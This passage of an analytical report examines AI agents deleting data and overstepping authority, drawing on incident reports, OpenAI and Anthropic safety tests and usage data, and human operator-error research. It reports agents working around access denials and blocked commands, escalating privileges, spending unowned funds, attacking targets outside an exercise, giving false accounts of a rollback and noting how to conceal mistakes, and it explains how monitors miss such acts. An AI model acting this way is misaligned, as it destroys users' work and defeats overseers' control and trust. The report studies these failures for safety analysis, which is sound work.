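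OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, or deleted data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to be involved "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he criticised the company for taking too long to reveal the breach. The delay could have mattered more than the breach itself, because the agency could not repair a flaw it did not know about, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime.

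Late discovery was common. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October had happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. By contrast, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the PocketOS deletion. A missing database stops customers from working, but an agent that copies files or spends from a forgotten wallet may leave nothing visibly broken. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent visible failures.

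### Why an apology is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane treats the answer as the agent speaking "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot.

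An agent's explanation of why it deleted something calls for caution because the model is producing a likely reply to the conversation so far, which includes its instructions, the command, the result and the user's complaint. Its only record of why it chose the command is any reasoning that the harness has kept in the conversation. A model that took no part in the deletion could write an equally convincing confession from the same text.

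One detail of the PocketOS confession fits this explanation. The agent's fullest quotation is of a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. The agent may have been right that the deletion violated the rule's purpose, but it worked this out in reply to an accusation. Its answer does not establish whether the rule influenced the original decision.

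An agent's account of its mistake can be accurate and still suggest the wrong fix. Suppose the engineer at the web shop angrily asks the log-file agent why it was so careless, and it answers that it failed to verify the path. That is true, but if the engineer then adds an instruction to verify every path, the next agent may check paths against the same outdated note.

The Replit agent's claim to have "panicked" is even less informative. People write that they panicked after an accident, so a model trained on human writing is likely to produce the phrase in a similar setting, whatever led to the deletion. Its statement about the rollback was false. OpenAI's reports give another reason to doubt agents' accounts of their own actions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol model in training left itself notes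 about concealing mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked".

An agent's statement is more useful when somebody can check it. Claude Opus 5's message that the database was gone helped its owner because it was prompt and the owner could confirm it. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is also better evidence than an apology. In the cryptocurrency case, the model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". It wrote this before anyone had accused it, so it probably didn't act out of ignorance of the permission problem. Written reasoning can still leave out things that influenced the choice.

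To establish a cause, an investigator could rerun the task many times on a copy of the system, changing one condition at a time. For the PocketOS incident, the investigator might remove the token, correct the mismatched credentials or tell the agent not to delete anything. Even without the experiment, a full log could show whether the agent had looked up what the volume contained. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public reporting usually excludes the most helpful records, such as the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its browsing history, partly because they may be sensitive.

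### From reports to rates

Calculating a failure rate from incident reports would also require the number of similar tasks that went well, which is missing. Fifty deletions would be alarming if agents had done 10,000 comparable jobs, but far less so if they had done a billion.

OpenAI's review is a partial exception, since the company said it covered billions of runs. But dividing the review's 19 entries by that number would not give a useful rate. A single entry can cover more than one event, and one covers 27 summaries in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore developers. Not every run gave the model a way to affect an outside system, and nobody knows how many cases the review missed. The review also found contacts that did no apparent harm. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) describes agents that read public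 information on two US agencies' websites, with no sign of a compromise.

Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who suffers the loss. Lemkin and Crane were founders who posted about their experiences, and Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. If an employee loses a folder and quietly restores it, the incident will probably not appear in any collection. Cases where an agent's wrong command was blocked will probably be missing too, although these near misses would help show which safeguards work.

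Companies also have reasons to keep incidents private. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such cases. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days, and the most severe within two, but the regulator need not publish them. OpenAI promised a voluntary reporting scheme after outsiders revealed that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says the field has no clear standard for such reports.

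Comparisons between companies are unreliable for the same reason. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources came from Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models), and three came from an OpenAI blog post. This mostly reflects which documents described incidents in enough detail to include. Claude models were involved in most of the deletions described above, but that would show they are more destructive than rival models only if both had done similar amounts of similar work. Similarly, each item on Crane's list of earlier failures by Cursor is worth investigating, but the length of the list does not measure the tool's risk.

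Several reports of one event may also come from one person's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of the Claude Opus 5 case: the developer's Reddit post and two retellings. One retelling dates the deletion to early August, although the database gives 28 July and Antipov had written about it by 30 July. The details are plausible and the developer had no obvious reason to invent them, but the retellings add no independent confirmation.

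Errors can also remain in incident databases after better information appears. Lemkin announced on 18 July 2025 that the rollback had worked, but the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the deletion of all backups and a significant loss of data but omits the later recovery. Both entries contain AI-generated text. A researcher who used them to estimate how often agents cause irreversible damage would wrongly count two cases in which the owners got their data back.

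## Developers' release tests and usage records

Incident reports leave out the jobs that went well, but a developer can count both successes and failures to calculate how often its agent fails. Before release, the developer can give a model thousands of tasks and record how many end in a destructive action. After release, it can use the records on its servers of what customers' agents do. But the developer decides what to count and which figures to publish.

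### Testing for overwritten work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, describes a test of whether a coding agent destroys the user's work. The testers plant a user's changes and data where they are likely to get in the agent's way, then give the agent a task. One score measures how well the agent leaves the planted material intact. An agent that did nothing would score perfectly, so a second score also requires the agent to complete the task correctly.

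| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (flagship) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 12%, a rise of about 40%. OpenAI calls Sol's score "slightly below" its predecessor's but doesn't give the number of tasks. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance with 100 tasks, but not with 2,000.

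GPT-5.5 and Sol may have been tested under different conditions. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. If GPT-5.5 had those instructions during the test, the comparison doesn't show that Sol is more careless. The tasks are also deliberately awkward, so 17% is not an estimate of how often Sol overwrites files in ordinary work.

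### Replaying employees' work

OpenAI's other method, deployment simulation, uses records of its employees' coding sessions. The company removes the last turn of each session and has the new model continue from there. The new model can't be allowed to change real systems, so another model imitates the tools, using a copy of the code and the results of earlier tool calls. A monitoring model then grades the new ending for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour "that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

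Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 covers much more than deletions, although some accounts treat this as a disclosure about deletions alone. OpenAI's text doesn't specify how much of the increase came from deletions. One of the three examples the company published from employees' use of Sol involved deletion. A user told Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

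In another example, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine to restart it. In the third, Sol falsely claimed to have verified an equation. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is part of the cause, and found that the effects could be stronger when Sol's instructions emphasised persistence. That agrees with the meltdown experiments, where a mode that kept Claude working towards a goal also seemed to increase unsafe behaviour.

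OpenAI described the rates as low, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a rough idea of how low. In a new simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above 73 times, or about once in 740 tasks. It flagged the newer GPT-6 Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600. The tasks differed from July's and the monitor covered more kinds of misbehaviour, so Sol's rate in the earlier card may have been different.

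A difference of 73 to 34 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the monitor's errors could affect both numbers. If false alarms are equally common for the two models, they can account for at most 34 of Sol's flags, since Astra had only 34. The number of cases the monitor missed has no such limit. The monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of Astra's improvement could come from revealing less. This matters less for severe destruction, which OpenAI's tests indicate a monitor can usually recognise from the actions alone.

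Astra also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though Astra had improved in other respects. In one flagged run, a user wanted test accounts added to a staging system. When Astra was denied access through the usual route, it used an administrative connection to write the accounts directly into the database. Researchers had produced the same kind of privilege escalation by deliberately introducing faults, but here it began with an ordinary request from an employee.

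### Tests of what follows a refusal

OpenAI has begun to test directly how agents respond to being blocked. In one test of simulated office work, an agent meets an "access denied" error or a similar warning and should respect it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, a second model blocks one of the agent's commands as unsafe. Sol retried the command or tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training was complete, so Astra could not have trained on them. The tests mostly involve low stakes, and Astra's result in the second doesn't establish that it respects every refusal.

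The UK's AI Security Institute found such an exception when it put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The result supports the view that agents overstep partly because nobody has told them where their authority ends. However, Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and it is unclear how much that influenced its behavior.

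Figures like these are hard to compare across companies or over time. The overwrite test appeared in the model-safety section in July, but OpenAI left it out of that section of the Astra card, so there is no later score to compare with Sol's 0.83. OpenAI has since released a newer Astra, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic has reported the same kind of behaviour in its own models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company found that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager and took risky actions without asking permission. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's main alignment concern about the later Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous, destructive or deceptive action in pursuit of a user's goal. Without a shared test, such descriptions can't show which company's agents are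 more destructive.

### Whether the warning predicted the deletions

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access to the models. Before the general release, thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that destructive actions were "a scary place to see performance going backwards". The models became generally available on 9 July, and within days users were reporting lost files and databases. One blog ran the headline "The Warning Was in the Manual", and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also notes that OpenAI had given prior warning.

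The warning was useful because it told users to supervise the agent, particularly during long work, and that it could occasionally delete important data. But it described an agent that goes further than its user intended, and most of the reported deletions look more like mistakes. According to Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent tried to create a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's folder, and then accidentally deleted the user's folder. This most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access and switched off both the sandbox and the automatic review of risky commands.

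The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* describes another case, in which an agent ran a project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the live database, because the project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database's. This resembles the outdated setup note at the web shop. A third report, eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, fits the warning better. The agent finished its task, then began a cleanup that the developer Joey Kudish had not requested. Even in that case, a wrong or incomplete path seems to have caused much of the damage.

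A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for overreach may miss errors like these, because an agent that mistakes a folder for a temporary one can delete it without writing anything suspicious.

A release test can also miss destructive actions if its setting differs from the one where people use the agent. For the September card, OpenAI ran Sol in simulated workplace programs such as email and sales software. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of runs, and in none once it had the standard instructions on when to ask for approval. Users had already reported deletions by coding agents with shell access, which the workplace test did not cover.

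The user reports can't confirm that Sol was more destructive than GPT-5.5 either. Sottiaux had investigated "a handful" of them and, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, said that such deletions happened "extremely rarely". Neither phrase comes with a number of runs, so they don't give a deletion rate to compare with GPT-5.5's. A new flagship model also attracts heavy use, which could produce more reports even if the rate were no higher.

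Better support for the forecast comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' real use of Sol, where level 3 actions increased by about as much as the simulation had indicated. This check is not independent, because it involved the same company's staff and the same kind of monitor. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and compared the results with the model's actual record. The median estimate for misaligned behaviour was wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 before that model's release, because it had since changed its method.

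### How people supervise agents

Usage records cover what simulations leave out, including the people meant to supervise the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. It measures turns, each lasting from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

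The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October and January, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and it then declined somewhat. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed to it, along with the models' ability.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking every step, and instead watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

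Experienced users probably don't simply stop paying attention, since they interrupt more often. The increase could also mean that they take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The records don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

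Interrupting an agent is also a weaker safeguard than approving its commands beforehand, because the command may already have run. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even an attentive owner might not have stopped it in time.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but it may not ask at the right moments, because it won't ask about a folder if it is confident in the wrong one.

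The share of permission requests that users accept would be a poor measure of how carefully they review them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only those two accepts 99.8%, while one who accepts everything without reading it accepts 100%. An operator should expect a high acceptance rate when an agent is mostly reliable, whether or not the review works. Telling the two users apart would require knowing which requests were dangerous and whether the user accepted them.

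Anthropic argues from its results that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from less friction. Its data are consistent with the argument but don't test it, because it did not compare how much damage occurred when people approved every action and when they did not.

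### The share of irreversible actions

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

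Even a share that small can amount to many actions. If the agents built on one company's models made 10 million tool calls a day and 0.8% were irreversible, they would take 80,000 irreversible actions a day. If they got 99.9% of those right, they would still make 80 irreversible mistakes a day, or about 29,000 a year. Many would be no worse than an email to the wrong customer, but this count gives them the same weight as a deleted database.

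The share of irreversible actions also depends on which calls are counted and whether the unit is a call or a job. Agents make many calls only to read something, which lowers the share. If three-quarters of all calls were read-only, 3.2% of the rest would be irreversible. At the overall rate, an agent would take an average of 0.8 irreversible actions in a 100-call job. Anthropic says its sample overrepresents work with many calls, such as repeated file edits, so the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be far higher than 0.8%.

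Small classification errors can greatly distort the count for such a rare category. The 0.8% of calls labelled irreversible amounts to about 8,000. If Claude had wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of those 8,000 would be errors. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' records by hand.

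Errors in the other direction are just as possible. Claude judged each call from its context, which may not show where a customer keeps its backups. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations.

People were less involved in harder work. Claude labelled 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes applied this label when no person was involved. The figures don't count any review that customers may do later, outside Anthropic's view.

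All of this evidence comes from one company's customers over a few months, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to test for and reverse. According to a later Anthropic report on sessions up to April 2026, the average Claude Code user uses the tool for 20 hours a week.

The study counts irreversible actions whether or not they were mistakes. To turn the 0.8% into a rate of harm, Anthropic would need to know how many of those actions were mistakes, and it would have to rely largely on customers to notice the damage and report it.

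## Comparison with human operators who hold the same permissions

Amazon argued that the December 2025 outage could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. People with administrator rights caused such outages long before agents had those rights, and they still do. They mistake one system for another, work around obstacles and rely on untested backups. Companies can reuse their existing safeguards for people if agents fail in the same ways, but some of those safeguards may protect less than they seem to if agents fail differently.

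### Two outages in 2017

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a service that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted most of the company's primary database, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The primary database served users, and a secondary copy could take over if the primary failed. That evening, a surge in load, partly due to spam, stopped the copying between them. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything again, but the copying program hung with no indication of why.

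At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files on the secondary, and decided to empty its folder again. The engineer ran the command on the primary by mistake, noticed after a second or two and stopped it. GitLab reported that only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained by then.

The backups had failed too. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database, so it stopped with an error each time, and the receiving mail server rejected its warning emails. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough, and nobody was responsible for testing them. An engineer had made the newest usable copy by hand about six hours earlier, for unrelated tests. Without it, GitLab would have had to use an automatic copy almost 24 hours old. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently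 lost the changes made since the manual copy, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

The deletion would probably not have helped even on the right server. Another engineer later explained that the copying program normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data, which GitLab's instructions did not mention.

Four weeks later, an employee of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, mistyped part of a command. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that the employee was authorised to run the command and was following an established procedure. The command should have removed a few servers from a billing system for S3, a service that stores other companies' files, but it removed a larger set, including servers that supported the index of every stored object in the region. AWS had to restart that index completely,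 which it had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to recover. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its status page because the tool for updating it depended on S3.

### Research on operator error

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examined more than a hundred failures that affected users of three large internet services. Operator error was the largest single cause at two of the services. At all three, more than half of the operator errors behind these failures were configuration errors.

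Hardware and software failed more often than operators made mistakes, but users noticed those failures less. If one server breaks, a spare can take over, whereas a wrong setting often applies to the whole service, including the spares. The damage from an operator's mistake therefore depended on how much of the system the change could affect, as it does with an agent.

Most operator errors happened during ordinary maintenance, and only a few during repairs of another problem. Operators may spend far more time on maintenance, so repairs aren't necessarily safer. This also doesn't conflict with the finding that faults make agents more dangerous, because that finding is based on the rate of harm with and without a fault.

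Oppenheimer and colleagues lost some of their source material because of an operator's mistake. One service kept its database of problem reports on one machine and a nightly copy on another. Its tape backup had been broken for a year and a half, but repairing it was a low priority because the copy existed. One evening the main disk failed, and later that evening, before anyone had noticed the failure, an operator wiped the machine that held the copy. The same command would have done little harm the day before, when the original database was still intact.

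Such studies report the share of failures that operators caused, so they can't show whether agents make mistakes more often than people. That share can also change when operators' error rate doesn't. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite two studies of Tandem computers, in which operators' share of failures fell from 42% to 15% within a few years while software's share rose from 25% to 55%. Operators' share may have fallen because they improved or because software became worse.

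*Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2004) comes closer to measuring an error rate. In its experiment, 21 volunteers, from students to professional administrators, maintained or repaired an imitation auction site while the researchers recorded every command. The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 sessions. Fourteen volunteers had to add a server using written instructions, and only two did so without a configuration mistake or unnecessary disruption. Experts also made mistakes in a significant fraction of their sessions, partly because they did most of the hardest tasks.

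Some of the volunteers' mistakes closely resemble those of agents. Three of four experts failed to identify a faulty disk after about two hours. Two of those three had seen the disk's error messages in a log and ignored them. Agents in failed runs also often had evidence of their mistake available. Other volunteers changed a setting simply because an error message suggested it. To compare failure rates fairly, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks on the same site, with the same permissions.

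### Slips, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified human errors by comparing what people did with what they intended. Darby (2014) explains in *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's books, that a slip occurs when the plan is right but the action departs from it, as when Reason spooned cat food into a teapot. A mistake occurs when the action follows the plan but the plan can't achieve the goal. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule or procedure.

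The GitLab engineer made a mistake by thinking that leftover files were the problem, then a slip by running the command on the wrong server. The AWS employee's wrong input was also a slip.

Slips are hard to identify in an agent because it has no settled intention to compare with its command. The closest substitute is any plan the model wrote beforehand. If the log-file agent writes that it will empty /data/shop/logs/old and then issues a command for /data/shop, the command looks like a slip. But an agent may not write a plan, and a plan it does write may have little influence on the command. Comparing the command with the engineer's request would show that something went wrong, but not whether the error was a slip or a mistake.

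The usual causes of slips have a partial parallel in language models. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* reports that in about 40% of absent-minded slips, a familiar routine replaces the intended action. In 1982, for example, a Welsh bus driver who normally drove his route in a single-decker took a double-decker under a low bridge, and six people died. Reason's general rule is that when attention or knowledge is incomplete, people fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. A language model also favours likely text, so it might produce a common path where the task needs an unusual one. The errors can look alike even if very different processes produce them.

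The category of mistakes fits agents better, because an investigator needs only the goal and the plan to identify one, and both are often in the record. James Reason separates mistakes in applying a familiar rule from mistakes in situations where no rule is available. The log-file agent made the first kind when it followed the normally sensible rule of trusting a project's documentation, even though the document was out of date. The PocketOS agent's guess that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging is closer to the second kind, since the agent had not looked up how the volumes worked.

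Violations are the hardest category to apply, because a violator has to know the rule and break it anyway. Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze, but it is unclear whether the model considered the instruction and overrode it or whether the instruction no longer influenced it by then. The OpenAI model that spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet is a stronger candidate, because it first questioned in writing whether it had permission.

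People may break rules to save time, to get around limits they consider unnecessary, or to meet demands they can't meet within the rules. James Reason thought that the operators at Chernobyl broke safety procedures partly because they were determined to finish a test. Agents that keep trying after a refusal behave similarly, though the pressure on them presumably comes from their training and instructions.

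Some agent failures have no obvious place in Reason's scheme. *TRAIL* describes agents that invent tool output. An engineer who reported the result of a command that never ran would usually be lying or confusing it with another command. Researchers therefore often classify agents' errors by where they appear. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates failures in reasoning, in control of the steps (such as repeating a step or stopping too early) and in carrying out actions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) groups more than sixty failure types from 27 papers into six clusters, each tied to a stage of the agent's work.

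These schemes avoid guessing at intentions, but they lose the distinction between overlooking a rule and disregarding it. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, for example, the category for failure to follow an instruction could cover both. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Repeating the rule might help if the agent overlooked it, but an agent that disregarded it calls for a control that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

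### The case against the comparison

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that safeguards designed for people may not catch the errors of language models. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so one error in calculus suggests that others are likely. They also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Models' errors, by contrast, seem to be spread at random across subjects, and they are worded as confidently as correct answers. In the essay's example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A reviewer who checked only the calculus would therefore miss errors in other subjects.

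The essay contains no measurements, and newer results support only part of it. Its claim about confidence is now too strong because recent models are better calibrated, though on GAIA their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues also found that confidence was somewhat less informative on GAIA's harder questions, although models varied considerably. An agent's doubts therefore give an operator some warning, but that warning may be weakest on harder tasks, where the operator most needs it.

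The claim that errors are random does not hold up well. METR's GPT-5 agent failed some tasks every time and completed others every time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), errors were concentrated in certain questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Schneier and Sanders have a stronger case that errors can cluster where people don't expect them. The people in Vafa and colleagues' study, for example, wrongly expected a model that could do economics to be able to do basic arithmetic.

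Their description of human error is also incomplete. It fits mistakes made through ignorance, but *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* explains that slips are most common in familiar, well-practised tasks. The AWS employee was using an established procedure and had no evident reason to feel unsure. Expertise can contribute to slips because practised people perform routine actions with little conscious attention.

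Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some model errors resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they can in an opinion poll. Models sometimes guess familiar place names such as "America" when asked about more unusual locations, and some recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some tricks for getting models to break their rules, such as pretending to be somebody else, also work on people, but one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words with keyboard symbols, which would not persuade a person.

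### Differences that matter for supervision

The table compares people and agents on seven points. No row comes from a direct trial of people and agents on the same server.

| Point | People | Agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often pause between commands | Usually several times faster on tasks they can do | Measured on test tasks |
| Fatigue | More errors when tired or distracted | No tiredness, but long conversations and earlier errors can reduce accuracy | Measured for models in experiments |
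| Learning from practice | Gain skill, along with habits that can cause slips | Model usually stays fixed until its developer updates it | Argument from how agents work |
| Memory of accidents | Can last for years | Depends on saved notes or later training | Argument |
| Fear of consequences | Present, but often a weak deterrent | No job or reputation to lose | Argument |
| Stopping to ask | Depends on the person and the pressure | Depends on the model, task and instructions | Measured for agents, but not against people |
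| Shared errors | Same training or poor instructions can mislead many people | Copies share the same model, and different models share many errors | Measured on test questions; argument for commands |

Human slowness gives protection mainly between commands. The GitLab engineer noticed the mistake almost immediately and still lost most of the database, because the computer deleted files as fast as it would have for an agent. But about half an hour passed between the secondary's failure and the deletion, which was long enough for a colleague to question the diagnosis. An agent could go through the same steps before anyone had read its first message.

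The role of fatigue in that outage is uncertain. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists it as a factor, but GitLab's own analysis of the causes does not. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to rotation is starting a new conversation that doesn't contain its earlier errors.

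An engineer who has emptied the wrong database will probably check the server's name for years afterwards. An agent starts its next session with no memory of the accident unless the harness has saved a record of it. But a developer can train the lesson into the next version of the model so that every copy has it, while a company has to teach each new engineer separately. That training may fail or introduce different errors.

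AI agents' lack of fear of punishment may not matter much. Darby lists the bad consequences that people associate with breaking rules, including accidents, sanctions and losing their job. Reason doubted that harsher penalties would help much, because a shortcut's benefits are immediate and most violators are never caught. Some models do respond to losses. In Barkan and colleagues' game, one learned to turn down more jobs after losing money on failures. But that model received feedback on every loss, whereas an agent working on a server may never find out what damage its mistake caused.

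Willingness to stop is harder to compare. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, but agents in the blocked software repairs usually continued long after they had enough evidence to stop. Some of Nagaraja and colleagues' volunteers gave up after 10 to 20 minutes, and the researchers then told them what was wrong. But the volunteers lost nothing by giving up, while an engineer whose customers are offline at midnight is under far more pressure to keep trying.

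### Copies that fail together

Companies often have a second person check important work, assuming that two people won't make the same mistake. That assumption is weaker for models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of different models on two collections of test questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one collection and 42% on the other, about double the baseline or more. Pairs from the same developer and pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. As models improve, a second model may therefore become a less independent check on the errors that remain.

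Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which would annoy a person. Like averaging, this can reduce random errors but not systematic ones.

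People share errors too. Reason cites British studies in which a few railway signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases where drivers passed a signal at danger. Those signals were probably hard to see or badly placed, rather than the drivers being careless. Copies of an agent could fall into this kind of trap more reliably. Suppose a company has fifty servers, each with the same outdated note about where the log folder is. Among fifty engineers, somebody might remember that the folder had moved and warn the others, but fifty copies of one agent could all delete the wrong folder within minutes. A model update could also change the behaviour of all fifty overnight.

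### Employee, contractor or program

A company can treat an agent like a new employee, a contractor or an ordinary program. Each comparison suggests a useful safeguard, though the support for these safeguards comes from argument rather than trials.

A new employee usually starts with limited access and close supervision, then gets more access and less supervision as trust grows. Rabanser and colleagues propose something similar for agents, with minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to live systems. But a good record predicts less about an agent than about an employee. An employee who handles difficult work well for six months can probably be trusted with simple work too, and will still be the same person next month. An agent's success at one task is weaker evidence about another, and its developer may replace the model at any time, in which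 case part of the agent's record would come from a system the company no longer uses.

A company that treated an agent like a contractor would give it a written scope and a separate account that expires when the job ends, and would inspect the work before accepting it. These measures suit agents well because their jobs often have a clear beginning and end. Stating what an agent may do also reduced unauthorised acts in Qu and colleagues' experiments. But a contract works partly because the contractor can be sued, lose future business or refuse a job that looks unsafe. An agent can't pay for a lost database, and its "contract" is only text in a prompt unless its account has the same limits. The company would have to bear the loss itself unless the supplier's terms allowed it to recover the money from the supplier.

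Engineers test an ordinary program before release, keep track of its version and restrict what it can do. After the S3 outage, for example, AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. Such a limit works the same way whether a wrong number comes from an engineer, a script or an agent.

An agent that passes a test may behave differently later, because it can choose different steps in each run and may find a way around a restricted tool. Comparing agents to programs is misleading if it suggests otherwise. AWS's limit would not stop an agent that could also shut the servers down through another tool. Even ordinary programs need monitoring, as GitLab's backup program showed when it failed silently.

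### Which safeguards carry over

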